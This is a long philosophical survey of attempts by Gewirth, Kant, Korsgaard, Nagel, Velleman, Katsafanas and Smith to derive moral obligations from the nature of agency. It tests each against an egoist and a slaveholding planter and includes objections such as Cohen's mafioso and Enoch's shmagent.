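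The second question has a fairly good answer. Albert can give up any particular project, but he needs freedom and well-being for whatever he takes up instead. Bauhn adds that a prudent person knows his purposes will change, so he wants to protect his ability to act in general. Bauhn calls this identifying with a "generic agent" and thinks that someone who does it must recognise the rights of all agents. But prudence gives Albert a reason to care about what he will be able to do at sixty, not about what Brenda will be able to do at that age, even though they will need much the same things.

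Beyleveld answers the first point by denying that Gewirth starts from what Albert wants. Albert has to accept that he ought to defend his freedom and well-being because he would otherwise misunderstand what it is to be an agent. Brenda has to accept that she ought to defend hers for the same reason, not merely a parallel one, as when two hungry people each have a reason to eat. Beyleveld concludes that Albert must see agency itself as giving each person's will authority over that person's own life. If Albert took the dose, he would be putting his will in charge of Brenda's life, where he has to recognise the authority of her will.

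Albert and Brenda may well have the same reason in this sense. But every runner in a race has the same reason to try to finish first, namely that she is in the race, and this gives none of them a reason to let another win. Albert can agree that being an agent requires Brenda, when she deliberates, to treat her own will as the authority on whether to defend her life. He would still need a reason to treat her will as an authority on what *he* does with the medicine.

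In *Protagonist and subject in Gewirth's argument for human rights*, Chitty traces the difficulty to how the argument begins. He distinguishes its protagonist, the person it is supposed to convince, from its subject, the person it is about. He argues that the early, prudential steps hold only because the two are the same person. Albert has to accept that he needs the medicine and ought to defend his life, but Brenda can accept that Albert needs it without drawing any practical conclusion. So the early steps cannot establish a claim about one person that binds another, which the later steps require.

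Beyleveld and Bos (2009), in *The Foundational Role of the Principal of Instrumental Reason in Gewirth's Argument*, reply that the argument gets its force from logical considerations that come before prudential ones. They argue that Albert has to consider his interests only because, as an agent, he has to reason from ends to means, and that this requirement does not itself depend on his interests. In their view, such logical considerations oblige him to grant rights to others whether or not it suits him. They accept that the argument still depends on considerations relative to the person deliberating.

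They are right that "take the means to your ends or give them up" is not advice to be selfish, since a saint has to follow it too. But the rule still directs each person to the means to *his own* ends. Albert can accept it for a wholly impersonal reason and still be led by it to Brenda's bag. Korsgaard, who reads Gewirth much as Williams does, tries instead to derive obligations to others from the value that each person places on her own humanity.

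### What a defender would have to prove

In *What Is Gewirth and What is Beyleveld?*, Beyleveld reduces the case for the principle to three claims. The first is that agents must accept that they should take the means to their ends. The second is that they need some things whatever their ends are. The third is that what agents must accept is "collectively universal", not merely "distributively" so. If it were distributively universal, Albert would have to defend his own freedom and well-being and Brenda hers. Collective universality requires each of them to respect what the other must defend.

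The first two claims are fairly secure, so nearly the whole dispute is about the third. The third repeats the step from "I must have this" to "others ought not to take it", since an "ought" that gives Brenda a reason to spare Albert would, once generalised, give him a reason to spare her. To establish it, a defender would have to show that Sidgwick's egoist, who accepts only the distributive version, has misunderstood what it is to act for a purpose. It is not enough to show that he is callous, or that he and Brenda are alike in every respect he can name, because he already admits the likeness.

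Beyleveld's fallback argument is that anyone who thinks all agents deserve equal concern and respect, and who accepts that agents must defend their own freedom and well-being, has to accept Gewirth's principle. This is useful to human rights lawyers, since the Universal Declaration of Human Rights begins by declaring everyone equal in dignity and rights. But the argument does not apply to someone who rejects equality, such as the planter.

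Beyleveld also tries to use this fallback against the egoist. If Albert treated Brenda's need for freedom and well-being exactly as he has to treat his own, he would have to grant her a right to them. Beyleveld argues that Albert must therefore already be claiming a right for himself, because otherwise treating her need in the same way could not produce one for her. But her right may come from the equal treatment itself. For example, a man who decides to treat his neighbour's hunger as he treats his own will share his lunch with him, but he need not have thought beforehand that his neighbour owed him lunch.

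## From valuing one's own ends to valuing every person

Gewirth started from what an agent needs, whereas Immanuel Kant, almost two centuries earlier, started from what an agent must think about her own will when she makes a decision. Kant argued that she must regard herself as free, and that anyone who does so must accept the moral law. Christine Korsgaard thinks his argument proves less than this, and she tries to complete it by showing that anyone who values anything must value humanity, in herself and in everyone else. If she is right, then whenever the planter decides that something is worth doing, he commits himself to a principle that forbids slavery.

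### Why a free will needs a law

Korsgaard (2024), in *How We Can Be Free*, uses a thought experiment to explain Kant's claim that people can act only "under the idea of freedom". Suppose that a device in your brain controls everything you think today. You decide to work, then realise that the device made you decide this. To defy it, you decide to go shopping instead, but then realise that the device must have caused that too. Trying to outguess the device will not help you decide, so you have to ignore it and choose as if you were free.

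Kant builds on this claim in the third part of his *Groundwork for the Metaphysic of Morals* (1785). He calls the principle on which a person acts her maxim, such as "I will exercise in order to stay healthy". His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A rational being has to regard her decisions as the work of her own reason, not as the effect of something outside it. So she has to regard her will as free.
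2. A will is a kind of cause, and causes work according to laws. So a free will also has a law.
3. Nothing outside the will can impose this law, or the will would not be free. So the will gives the law to itself, which Kant calls autonomy.
4. Such a law cannot depend on any particular desire or authority. All it can require is that her maxims be fit to serve as laws.
5. So she has to act only on maxims that she could will as universal laws. This is the categorical imperative, which Kant takes to be the principle of morality.

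Kant thinks that a being who can act only under the idea of freedom has to accept the same laws as a being who is free. This is a claim about what such a being is committed to, and Kant does not try to prove here that anyone really is free. His argument would therefore still hold if we discovered that brain chemistry causes all the planter's decisions.

The argument is more vulnerable at step 4. The planter notices that he wants money, thinks it over, and decides to act on that desire. He can regard this decision as entirely his own, but it does not follow that he must decide by a law that takes no account of what he wants. According to *Reason, Freedom and Morality*, critics often complain that Kant equivocates on "free". A will may be free in the sense that nothing else makes its decisions, yet not free in the stronger sense of acting on a law independent of all its desires.

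Kant had a different worry, that he might be arguing in a circle. Perhaps people think of themselves as free only because they already believe the moral law applies to them. He answered that a person can consider herself from two standpoints. As she appears to the senses, she belongs to the world of nature, where causes determine everything. But her reason produces ideas that the senses could never supply, so she has to count herself a member of an "intelligible world" that underlies the world of nature. As a member of that world she wills the moral law, but she experiences it as an "ought" because she also has desires that pull against it.

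This answer has persuaded few people. *About the Groundwork* reports two objections to it. H. J. Paton argues that Kant needs a separate proof that rational beings in an intelligible world would be free, and Karl Ameriks argues that merely belonging to such a world does not show that they are free. Korsgaard adds that producing ideas is an exercise of theoretical reason, so it is little evidence of whether reason can direct what people do.

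Kant also thought ordinary experience confirmed his conclusion. He said that even the worst villain, when he sees examples of honesty and kindness, wishes he had these qualities, and that only his impulses prevent him. This is probably true of many villains, but the planter thinks abolitionists are sentimental and does not wish to be like them.

### The fact of reason

In the *Critique of Practical Reason* (1788), Kant says that the moral law neither needs nor can have a deduction, his term for an argument that establishes our right to a claim. He holds that people are conscious of the law as a "fact of reason" and learn from it that they are free. In his example, a prince threatens to execute a man unless the man gives false evidence against an innocent person. The man may not know whether he would refuse, but he admits that he could, because he is aware that he ought to.

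Kant seems to have reversed his argument between 1785, when he argued from freedom to morality, and 1788, when he argued from morality to freedom. Tenenbaum, in *The Idea of Freedom and Moral Cognition in Groundwork III*, notes that all commentators take Kant to hold that freedom and morality imply each other, so they disagree only about how he gets from one to the other. Schönecker, in *Why there is no fact of reason in the Groundwork*, thinks that the fact of reason replaces the earlier deduction. Others have said that Kant retreated into dogmatism because he could not make his proof work.

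Ware (2016), in *Kant's deductions of morality and freedom*, denies that Kant reversed his position between the *Groundwork* and the *Critique of Practical Reason*, because he thinks the intelligible world of the *Groundwork* was already a moral idea. Beyleveld, in *Transcendental Arguments for a Categorical Imperative as Arguments from Agential Self-Understanding*, also thinks Kant never changed his mind, but for nearly the opposite reason. On his reading, Kant calls the moral law a fact of reason because anyone who denies it misunderstands what it is to be an agent. He points out that Kant refused to treat this fact as empirical and wrote in the *Critique* that the *Groundwork* had justified a formula of the law.

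If Schönecker is right, Kant eventually relied on an awareness of duty that the planter may say he lacks. If Ware is right, Kant relied on something moral from the start. Kant still has an argument to offer people who feel no such duty only on Beyleveld's reading, and Beyleveld aims to explain that argument rather than defend it.

A footnote in Kant's later book on religion makes Beyleveld's reading harder to accept. Korsgaard quotes the footnote as evidence of a mistake Kant never corrected. Kant imagines a supremely rational being that works out how to satisfy as many of its inclinations as possible and never suspects there is a moral law. If the law were not given to us from within, he says, "no amount of subtle reasoning on our part would produce it". This being takes means to its ends and reasons without fault, so it is a rational agent in the thin sense. Kant appears to concede that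 such an agent need not be committed to morality.

Korsgaard thinks Kant was wrong to assume that "take the means to your ends" gets its force from desire, so that only the moral law needed a special explanation. A man who merely wishes he were healthy has no reason yet to exercise. He has one once he *wills* to be healthy, and the rule that he must then take the means applies to every rational being, whatever it desires. In her view, both this rule and the moral law come from what it is to will something. A person has to take the means in order to be an effective cause, and she has to act on a principle of her own for the effects to be hers.

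Korsgaard's comparison is awkward for Hume's followers, who usually accept the rule that we should take the means to our ends but find the moral law mysterious. But "act on a principle of your own" is not yet a moral demand. Korsgaard acknowledges this and says Kant still had to prove that the principles we ought to treat as laws are those we would treat as laws for anyone in our circumstances.

### The false promise and the narrowed maxim

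Kant's test for maxims, the formula of universal law, works best on his own example of a false promise. A man's maxim is "When I need money, I will borrow it and promise to repay it, although I know that I can't." If everyone in need did this, lenders would stop believing such promises, and he could not get a loan by making one.

Korsgaard notes in *Mill, Kant, Griffiths, and Williams on Raskolnikov's Crime* that philosophers disagree about where the contradiction lies. On what she calls the practical contradiction interpretation, the liar wills an end and also wills a world in which his means would not achieve it. This answers one version of the charge that the formula is empty. G. W. F. Hegel objected that a world without property contains no contradiction, so the formula cannot condemn theft unless one already assumes that there ought to be property. The same could be said of promises,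 but the liar needs other people to keep their promises so that someone will believe his.

He might try to pass the test by narrowing his maxim to "When I need money on my fortieth birthday and the lender keeps bees, I will make a false promise." Even if everyone acted on this maxim, so few people would meet its conditions that lenders would still trust borrowers, and his false promise would work. Kant's defenders reply that a maxim is the principle a person actually acts on. This man would have lied on another day to a lender who kept no bees, so the birthday and the bees are not part of his maxim.

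That is a fair reply to someone who invents conditions to get through the test, but some people have narrow principles and live by them. The planter's maxim is "I will make people work my land if their mothers were slaves, in order to grow cotton cheaply." He holds the condition sincerely and would never enslave a neighbour's child, however much he needed a field hand. If everyone acted on this maxim, he would still get his cotton picked, because forcing people to work does not depend on their trust the way a false promise does.

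Kant has a second test, which rules out maxims that could be universal laws but that no rational person could will to be laws. He thought that nobody could will a world in which people never helped each other, since everyone will sometimes need help. The planter's maxim passes this test too, because he can will that everyone act on it, given that his own mother was free. A Kantian could ask him to choose without knowing who his mother was, but the planter would need a reason to ignore something he knows.

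In *The Sources of Normativity*, Korsgaard (1992) distinguishes the categorical imperative, which tells a person to act on some law, from what she calls the moral law, which limits that person to maxims that every rational being could accept as terms of cooperation. In her view, Kant's argument from freedom supports only the categorical imperative, because it does not settle whom the law has to cover. Someone who treats every passing wish as a reason has a law of a sort. So does an egoist, whose law covers the interests of his whole life, or someone whose law covers his family or nation. Korsgaard concludes that the moral law has content but that the argument from freedom does not establish it.

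Kant supplied content with another formula, which forbids treating humanity, in oneself or anyone else, merely as a means and never as an end. *Gewirth versus Kant on Kant's Maxim of Reason* rejects this formula and takes the content from Gewirth's principle instead. Unlike Kant's formula, Gewirth's principle generally leaves people free to harm themselves. Both plainly rule out slavery. Kant defended his formula by arguing that each person necessarily regards his own existence as an end in itself, and that every other rational being does so on the same ground. The planter can ask why he must regard himself this way, and why other people's importance to themselves should matter to him.

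### Korsgaard's regress to humanity

A nurse at the end of a double shift wants to stay in her chair, and a patient rings. A tired dog would simply lie there. The nurse can notice her wish and ask whether it is a good enough reason to ignore the bell. She gets up, because she is a nurse and nurses answer bells. In Korsgaard's terms, being a nurse is one of her practical identities, meaning a description under which she values herself and finds her life worth living. Korsgaard's argument then runs:

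1. A person who can reflect on her desires needs a reason before she can act on one.
2. She finds reasons by asking what fits a practical identity that she values.
3. She could give up almost any particular identity, but she has to have some. Otherwise she would have no reasons and could not act.
4. This need does not come from her being a nurse. It comes from her being human, that is, a reflective animal that needs reasons.
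5. Her identities can matter only if it matters that she, as such a being, has what she needs. So if she values any of them, she has to value her own humanity.
6. Reasons are public. They can have force for more than one person.
7. So she has to value humanity in other people too.

Step 2 applies even to a person who does whatever he feels like. Korsgaard says that such a person treats the desire of the moment as a reason and thinks of himself as the slave of his passions.

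Steps 1 to 5 are a regress in which each answer to "why does this matter?" rests on another until the nurse reaches something she cannot give up. Korsgaard (2021), in *Valuing Our Humanity*, reports that many readers could not see why the source of all value must itself be valuable. Their doubt is reasonable, since a person needs eardrums to enjoy a concert, but her enjoyment does not show that she values her eardrums for their own sake.

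She now thinks she can do without the general principle. She says that to value a person is to treat what matters to them as worth pursuing. Someone who collects stamps only because they care about stamps treats their caring as reason enough, and to treat it that way is to value oneself.

This is a better argument, but it also makes the conclusion easier to accept. Valuing oneself now requires little more than treating one's own interests as reasons, which Sidgwick's egoist already does. The argument also has to rule out a simpler account of the nurse, on which she gets up because the patient is thirsty. If thirst gives her a reason whether or not she values being a nurse, she need not trace that reason back to her own importance. Korsgaard rejects this kind of realism because she thinks people believe in such reasons only if they are already confident that morality makes justified claims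 on them. She may be right, but the planter can disagree without contradicting himself, for example by holding that honour is simply worth having.

### Cohen's mafioso

The 1996 book of the lectures included a commentary by the political philosopher G. A. Cohen, who thought Korsgaard overstated the connection between obligation and a person's identity. In a passage that Downing quotes, Cohen says that he could give nothing to distant people who are dying, believe that this was wrong, and still be himself. He might even think "how typical of me, to be so bloody selfish".

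In his best-known objection, Cohen grants Korsgaard the connection and considers what follows from it. He describes an idealised mafioso who lives by a code of strength and honour. This man does not think that he should relieve suffering because it is suffering, or keep a promise because it is a promise. When the code requires something hideous and he is tempted to run away, he steels himself, because he could not live with himself if he ran. He has stepped back from a desire, rejected it because of who he is, and obeyed a law that he gives himself. On Korsgaard's account, he therefore seems to have an obligation to do the hideous thing.

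Korsgaard agreed in her reply that the mafioso's obligation is real, and she declined to say that only moral obligations count. But she argued that reflection itself requires one to keep going until one reaches an answer that leaves nothing further to ask. If the mafioso had done this, he would have asked why it matters to be a man of honour, and would have arrived at the value of humanity. She concluded that he also has a deeper obligation to give up his way of life. *Deep Reflection* (2016) defends her on similar grounds, arguing that Cohen overlooks how much immoral conduct results from inadequate reflection.

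Many gangsters surely do avoid thinking about what they do. But suppose that this one thinks hard, and decides that a man without honour is worth nothing and that this needs no explanation. Korsgaard would say that he has stopped too soon. Yet he can also ask her why it matters whether human beings have what they need. Her answer is that he has no option but to say that it matters, because otherwise he could not act. That is a claim about what he has to accept, and it would satisfy him only if he took his being unable to do without a belief as a reason for the belief. (Someone might also decline to care about being an agent at all.)

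Even if reflection did lead the mafioso to value his identity as a human being, it might not tell him what to do. In a note to her lectures, Korsgaard says that the laws of this fundamental identity do not necessarily override the laws of less fundamental ones. The mafioso could then have an obligation to spare a shopkeeper and another to kill him, and her argument does not establish that the first takes priority. A defender who wants to show that immorality is always irrational has to add that moral obligations always take priority.

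By step 5 the mafioso values his own humanity, and he can easily see that the shopkeeper values his own too. He may conclude that each of them has a strong reason to use a gun against the other.

### Nagel on being one person among others

Korsgaard accepts that consistency alone requires the mafioso to admit only that the shopkeeper's humanity gives the shopkeeper reasons, not that it gives the mafioso any. She notes that critics make this objection to Gewirth and also to Thomas Nagel's *The Possibility of Altruism* (1970), which tried to show that a person who ignores other people's reasons does not fully grasp that those people are real.

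Nagel's model was prudence. A woman who will be in Rome in six weeks has a reason to start learning Italian now, even if she has no present desire to speak it. If she saw no reason to begin because the trip was still in the future, she would be treating the future as less real than the present. Nagel thought that an egoist makes the same mistake about persons. In outline, he argued:

1. I am only one person among others who are equally real. So whatever I judge about myself in the first person, I must also be able to judge about myself impersonally, as about anyone.
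2. When I judge that I have a reason to escape some pain, I accept a justification for doing something about it.
3. So I must accept the same justification when I judge impersonally that this person has a reason to escape the pain.
4. I can do that only if the pain gives a reason to anyone, not just to the person who has it.
5. So all genuine reasons are agent-neutral.

Nagel called the failure to make such impersonal judgments practical solipsism. But the planter seems able to avoid it without accepting step 4. He can say, "That planter has a reason to escape his pain, as everyone has a reason to escape his own." Then he notices that he is that planter, and acts. He thinks his slaves are as real as he is and have the same kind of reason. *Rationality and the Structure of the Self, Volume I* raises the related difficulty that Nagel has to show why practical solipsism is a real condition and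 not just a way of talking that someone could avoid by rewording his principles.

The comparison with prudence is also weaker than it looks, because the woman who studies Italian will need it herself in Rome, whereas the planter will not become one of his field hands.

Nagel later gave up the claim that all reasons are agent-neutral. In *The View from Nowhere* (1986), he accepted that a person who looks at the world impersonally can recognise reasons that belong only to particular people. Someone who badly wants to climb Kilimanjaro has a reason to train for it, but other people need not have a reason to want him to succeed. Nagel still held that everyone has a reason to want pain to stop, whoever is suffering. That claim, if true, would be enough to challenge the planter. But once Nagel allowed that some reasons are agent-relative, he could no longer show that the planter was a solipsist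 merely because he treated a reason as his own. He had to argue that pain in particular gives everyone reasons, and the planter can deny that without denying that other people exist.

### Whether reasons are public

Korsgaard argues that reasons are never private, and she models this argument on Wittgenstein's argument against a private language. She thinks philosophers who try to argue an egoist into caring about others concede too much when they accept that his reasons are private and then look for something to make him take other people's reasons into account.

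Suppose you have a sensation that you cannot describe to anyone, and you call it "S". The next day you feel something and write "S" in your diary. If S is just whatever makes you feel like writing "S", you cannot be wrong. But a word that you cannot misuse has no meaning, because a meaning is a rule about how one *ought* to use a word. So there could not be a language that only one person could understand. Korsgaard says that reasons are similar, because to call something a reason is to say that someone ought to act on it, which requires one party to make a law and another who might disobey it.

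However, she finds both parties inside a single person, in the self that thinks and the self that acts. She also says that Wittgenstein's argument rules out only a language that nobody else could learn, not a personal one. The parallel conclusion is that a person could in principle explain any of his reasons to others. Suppose Albert wants the last dose of medicine and explains his reason to Brenda, who has it. Brenda understands his reason but keeps the dose. They share the reason in that both understand it, but Korsgaard needs it to count in favour of the same action for both of them.

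She tries to supply this with an example from ordinary life. If I call your name in the street, she says, you can walk on, but you will then be ignoring me, and you will probably feel that you owe me an excuse. In her view, disregarding a person's demand is as hard as hearing your own language as noise. She concludes that by calling you I have given you a reason to stop.

The observation is accurate, but an egoist can call it a mere fact about psychology. In a note, Korsgaard states her claim more strictly, saying that other people's needs and demands are "incentives", which we consider as possible reasons just as we do our own desires. The nurse's wish to stay in her chair was also an incentive, and she rejected it. If the planter hears a slave ask for rest, considers the request and turns it down, he seems to have done all that this version of the claim requires.

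Korsgaard also describes a student and a teacher looking for a time to meet. They work out together what to do, rather than each consulting private reasons and announcing a decision. She asks why this should not be what usually happens when people talk. Perhaps it is, but the planter and his cotton broker can also agree on a time to meet while each thinks only of his own convenience. The example shows that people can reason together, but not that they must whenever they talk. In *The Reasons We Can Share* (1993), Korsgaard calls values "intersubjective" and says that they depend on the structure of personal relations. This is plausible for friends and colleagues, but the relation between an owner and a slave also has a structure, and someone who objects to it needs a standard from outside the relation.

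Her last argument comes from Nagel. A stranger is tormenting you, and you ask how he would like it if someone did that to him. Korsgaard thinks he would resent it, not just dislike it, and would think that his tormentor had an obligation to stop. He would think so simply because he is a person, so he has to admit that you, also a person, can put him under the same obligation. She adds that he could avoid admitting this only by failing to see himself as one person among others, and that he cannot fail to see this if he understands what you say.

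This works on anyone who feels resentment, which is nearly everyone, and it may be the most effective thing to say to a real tormentor. But the argument depends on that resentment, and someone can understand the question without feeling any. Beyleveld, in *Korsgaard v Gewirth on Universalisation*, objects that the appeal to language shows at most why Albert has to treat Brenda as an agent if she behaves like one. He also thinks Korsgaard does not need this appeal. If Albert has to regard himself as a law to Brenda simply because he is an agent, it follows by logic alone that she is a law to him.

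Beyleveld is right about the logic. But the planter, who claims no right against an enslaver, does not regard himself as a law to other people either. He understands the tutor's question about how he would like to be a slave, and truthfully answers that he would hate it.

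## Whether the aims built into action yield binding norms

Korsgaard's regress argument starts from what a person values, and the planter could accept much of it while valuing only himself. Other constitutivists think instead that action has an aim, as chess does, and that anyone who acts is already trying to meet a standard. If that standard favoured morality, the planter would be failing at what he was already trying to do, whatever he valued.

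Checkmate is a constitutive aim of chess, meaning an aim that a person must have in order to be playing at all. It also sets a standard, since a move is better as a chess move the more it helps to bring about checkmate. A player who wants to checkmate her opponent but leaves her queen undefended and loses it has played badly, and she will admit it, because she has made her own aim harder to achieve. A man who is moving the pieces to make a pretty pattern makes no mistake when he loses his queen, because he isn't playing chess, even if all his moves are legal.

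If action also has a constitutive aim, the planter cannot say he does not care about it, because he pursues it whenever he acts. The standard also does not depend on moral facts that exist apart from agents and that he might claim not to see. Enoch, the best-known critic of this thought, calls it natural and attractive for that reason in *Constitutivism on rabbits hats and holy grails*.

The aim must also be one that people can fail to achieve. Ferrero notes the worry that constitutivists might leave no room for bad actions, because anyone who broke the rules of action would not be acting. If buying a slave broke those rules, it would not be an action, and we could no more criticise the planter for it than for sneezing. The woman who lost her queen suggests a reply, since she had the aim of chess but pursued it badly. But then the aim of action can't be justice, because the planter acts all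 the time without aiming at justice. Constitutivists have to find an aim that he does have, and then show that he would pursue it better if he freed his slaves.

### Making sense to oneself

David Velleman thinks action aims at self-understanding. In an example from his early work, a man walking up Fifth Avenue suddenly cannot remember what he is doing there, and he stops. He stops because people want to know what they are doing and hold back from doing things they cannot explain to themselves. Velleman thinks this desire operates in the background of every action. A hungry man eats because he is hungry, but his desire to make sense to himself helps determine which of his desires he acts on and how he fits them together. On this account, a reason for doing something is a consideration in light of which doing it would make sense to the agent.

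Keeping slaves makes sense to a planter who wants to be rich, whose father kept slaves, and who thinks abolitionists are sentimental. If he freed his slaves tomorrow, he would be unable to explain why. The aim of self-understanding, which Velleman attributes to action, therefore seems to give him more reason to keep his slaves than to free them.

Velleman calls his theory "merely pro-moral", because the aim of self-understanding encourages people to develop moral ways of life but does not guarantee that everyone always has reason to act morally. The encouragement comes mostly from living with others. People find it easier to understand themselves when their values fit together and when the people they deal with understand them too. A planter who teaches his children that all men are brothers and then sells a man will find it harder to explain his conduct to others and to himself. But he can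 remove the conflict by changing what he teaches, and slave societies have produced many sermons, novels and works of science that would help him do so.

Critics make a similar complaint about laziness. A lazy man who does what makes sense for someone like him stays in bed, and they find it odd to conclude that he has most reason to do so. Velleman answers that a man whose laziness conflicts with his ambitions would be easier to understand without it, so he has reason to reform. But Velleman admits that some people are in a "rational dead end", where the effort of reforming would make no sense for them as they are. The planter has even less reason to reform than they do, because he has no conflict to resolve.

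### Overcoming resistance

Paul Katsafanas takes two constitutive aims from Friedrich Nietzsche. One is that a person who acts deliberately aims to approve of what he does, with an approval that would survive his learning more about his motives. A planter who thinks he keeps slaves for their own good, and who would be ashamed to discover that he does it for money, fails by this standard. A planter who already knows that he does it for money, and approves, does not fail in this way.

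The other aim is what Nietzsche called the will to power. Katsafanas takes this to be a desire to meet resistance and overcome it, not a wish to dominate people. On his view, this is why people climb mountains and do crosswords when they could do nothing. If everyone has this aim whenever they act, everyone has some reason to prefer a hard task to an easy one and to criticise values that favour a life of comfort.

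These are constraints on what people should value, but they are not moral principles. The planter could reply that running an estate full of people who want to escape is the hardest task he knows. The aim may also apply to fewer actions than Velleman's. Someone who lies down in a hammock is acting, but it is hard to see what resistance he hopes to meet. Katsafanas supports the claim with an account of human drives, so even if he is right about people, a rational agent with a different psychology might not have this aim.

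### What an ideal agent would want

Michael Smith hopes for a much stronger result, an argument that each of us would choose to act morally if we had, and used, the capacity to respond rationally to our circumstances. *A constitutivist theory of reasons* (Smith 2013) calls such an argument the "holy grail of moral philosophy". The main obstacle is Hume's view of rationality. Smith imagines a man who tortures a baby for fun, knows exactly what he is doing, and wants only to have fun. On Hume's view, nobody can fault this man's reasoning, and he might even have been irrational to refrain, because he would have passed up the best means to the only thing he wanted.

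Smith traces this result to Hume's point that wanting something for its own sake cannot be true or false, and his assumption that every reason supports the truth of something. Parfit answers that the nature of suffering gives everyone a reason to want it to stop, and that nobody can explain what a reason is in simpler terms. Smith finds the second claim incredible, because he thinks philosophers can explain what a reason for belief is. In *Rethinking the Moral Problem*, Smith (2024) also rejects his earlier explanation of how reasons apply to wanting something for its own sake, and looks for a better one in the nature of agency.

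His idea is that "agent" is a word like "toaster". To know what a toaster is for is to know what makes a toaster good, and to know what an agent is may be to know what makes an agent good at being one. In outline, his argument runs:

1. An agent is a being that finds out what the world is like and gets what it wants there. An ideal agent does both as well as possible.
2. These two tasks can conflict. A man who wants to believe that he is a great poet can get his wish by ignoring his reviews, but then he is worse at finding out the truth.
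3. An ideal agent has to be proof against such conflicts, whatever else she happens to want. So she must have a strong desire not to interfere with her own use of her rational capacities.
4. Inquiries and plans take time, so she also relies on her later self. She must therefore want to help her later self to have rational capacities, and not to interfere with their use.
5. It would be arbitrary to care about these capacities in herself and not in others. So she must want to help everyone to have rational capacities, and not to interfere with anyone's use of them.
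6. What a person has reason to do depends on what he would want if he were an ideal agent.
7. So everyone has reason to help others to have rational capacities and not to interfere with their use.

Slavery interferes with people's use of their rational capacities about as thoroughly as anything can. If the argument works, the planter has a reason to free his slaves that does not depend on anything he now wants.

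The conclusion covers much of morality besides slavery. It counts against lying, which interferes with people's attempts to find things out, and in favour of schools. Smith (2025), in *The Ethics of Agency*, develops it into two moral principles that people have to weigh against each other. One resembles the deontologist's rules against doing certain things to people even for good ends, and the other resembles the consequentialist requirement to bring about the best results. *Which Moral Requirements Does Constitutivism Support?* (2016) examines what morality would follow from a view of this kind, leaving aside whether constitutivism is true. It notes that a requirement with these two parts, helping and not interfering, has been popular with philosophers since at least the 1990s. Smith also says that his approach includes a large non-moral part and covers how people should balance moral considerations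 against the rest.

Smith's 2025 essay explains why he thinks ethics needs such a foundation. Many moral philosophers follow John Rawls, who proposed that we adjust our principles and our judgments about particular cases until they fit together. Smith objects that someone might start out confident in morally unacceptable judgments and still hold them at the end. The planter could do this, since his judgments about slavery fit his principles well. A derivation from the nature of agency would not have to start from anyone's moral judgments.

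### From oneself to others

Bukoski's *A Critique of Smith's Constitutivism* (2016) attacks the argument at length. According to Lindeman's *Functional Constitutivism's Misunderstood Resources*, Bukoski objects partly that Smith cannot defend several of the premises he needs to show that an ideal agent would have these desires.

Step 3 is already open to doubt. An agent who wants only cotton and money, and has no wish to deceive himself, will not face the poet's problem, so it is not obvious why he needs a special desire to protect him from it. Smith can reply that an ideal agent should not depend on luck in this way, just as a good bridge should be able to withstand strong winds even if they never occur.

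Step 5 is much harder to defend. According to step 4, an ideal agent cares about her later self's capacities because she relies on her later self to finish what she starts. The planter relies on his later self in this way, since he will lose the crop he planted in April if he cannot think clearly in August. But he does not rely on his field hands to be free and educated, and he would lose the crop if they were. So the reasoning in step 4 gives a difference between his later self and other people, and it is not arbitrary for him to distinguish between them on that basis.

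Smith could point out that everyone relies on other people too. The planter learned arithmetic from a schoolmaster and learns the price of cotton from his broker. This gives him a reason to want his broker to be well informed, but not his slaves, and he may have a strong reason to keep them from learning to read. To extend the argument to the slaves, Smith needs the claim that if a difference between times does not matter, a difference between persons cannot matter either. Nagel's comparison between altruism and prudence relied on a similar claim, which the planter could reject.

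Lindeman replies that Smith can answer Bukoski, and that critics have overlooked strengths in Smith's kind of explanation. One advantage over Velleman's is that it doesn't require the planter to already have the desires in question. The planter could be a bad agent even if he has never wished to help anyone, just as a blunt knife is a bad knife even though nothing in it is trying to be sharp. But he may have no reason to care that he is a bad agent.

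### Enoch's shmagent

Suppose that the chess player is about to win when the building starts to collapse. Advancing her rook is still the best chess move, but she should run. The standards of chess tell her what to do only if she has some reason to be playing chess. Enoch thinks that the same is true of action. He grants, for the sake of argument, that action has a constitutive aim and that this aim makes some actions better than others, as actions. He then argues:

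1. The standards of an activity give a person reasons only if he has a reason to take part in it.
2. So the standards of agency give him reasons only if he has a reason to be an agent.
3. The standards of agency cannot supply that reason, because they give him no reasons until he has it.
4. So at least one reason does not come from the nature of agency, and constitutivism is not the whole truth about reasons.

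Enoch illustrates this with a character he calls a shmagent, who is very like an agent but lacks whatever aim the constitutivist has picked out. When a constitutivist tells him that he cannot really act without this aim, he replies, in a speech that Ferrero quotes, "I am perfectly happy being a shmagent", and goes on performing "shmactions". The planter could likewise tell Smith that even if he is a bad agent, he may still be an excellent shmagent, and that his cotton will sell for the same price.

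The objection is about authority, so it would apply even if Smith's derivation were flawless and every ideal agent were kind. It does not by itself support the planter, because Enoch believes there are reasons that do not depend on anyone's aims. He denies only that they come from the nature of action.

### Asking the question from inside

Ferrero answers that agency differs from chess in two ways. First, it has the largest jurisdiction of any activity. Someone is acting whether she plays chess, gives it up or takes up the violin. Second, agency is closed under reflection. A chess player who asks whether she should be playing is not making a move in chess, but someone who asks whether he should be an agent is weighing reasons for doing something, which only an agent can do.

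So if the shmagent really asks why he should be an agent, he is one already. If he isn't, he can at most produce the right sounds, and Ferrero says these would matter no more than those of a parrot taught to recite them.

Ferrero does not deny that people can stop being agents, as they do when they fall asleep or kill themselves. But a man who considers suicide is still looking for a good enough reason, and if he finds one, he has to take the means to his end, so he uses his agency even in ending it.

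Enoch had also suggested that the shmagent might take part in action half-heartedly, without accepting its aim as his own. People can do this in chess. A man forced to play at gunpoint can make legal and even clever moves with no interest in winning, and he will cheat as soon as it helps him get away. Ferrero points out that this man is pretending to play chess, and that he pretends wholeheartedly and for a reason. Pretending is itself an action, so nobody can pretend to act without acting.

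In a related argument, Velleman says that "Why should I?" makes no sense without a standard for a correct answer, just as "How does one win?" makes no sense until someone specifies the game. He thinks the aim of action supplies the standard when the question is what to choose. But this assumes what he needs to show. A father who lets his daughter beat him at chess has a good reason to make bad moves, and that reason does not come from chess. Similarly, someone might have reasons for a choice that do not come from the aim of choosing.

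Ferrero thinks a person can judge agency by its own standards without circularity, because she is using those standards to answer a practical question, whether to go on being an agent, and not asking whether they are the correct standards for answering practical questions. He adds that her answer could be no.

### Unavoidable and unjustified

Enoch replied that showing something to be unavoidable does not show it to be justified. He describes himself as a grudging patriot. He thinks patriotism is morally unjustified, but the national anthem moves him, and he cares how his country's tennis team does in the Davis Cup. He has tried to stop caring and failed. If someone tells him, "But you do care!", they are right, but this does not show that he should care. *New Shmagency Worries* (Leffler 2019) quotes a passage in which Enoch says that inferring "you should" from "you inescapably do" is no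 better than inferring it from "you actually do".

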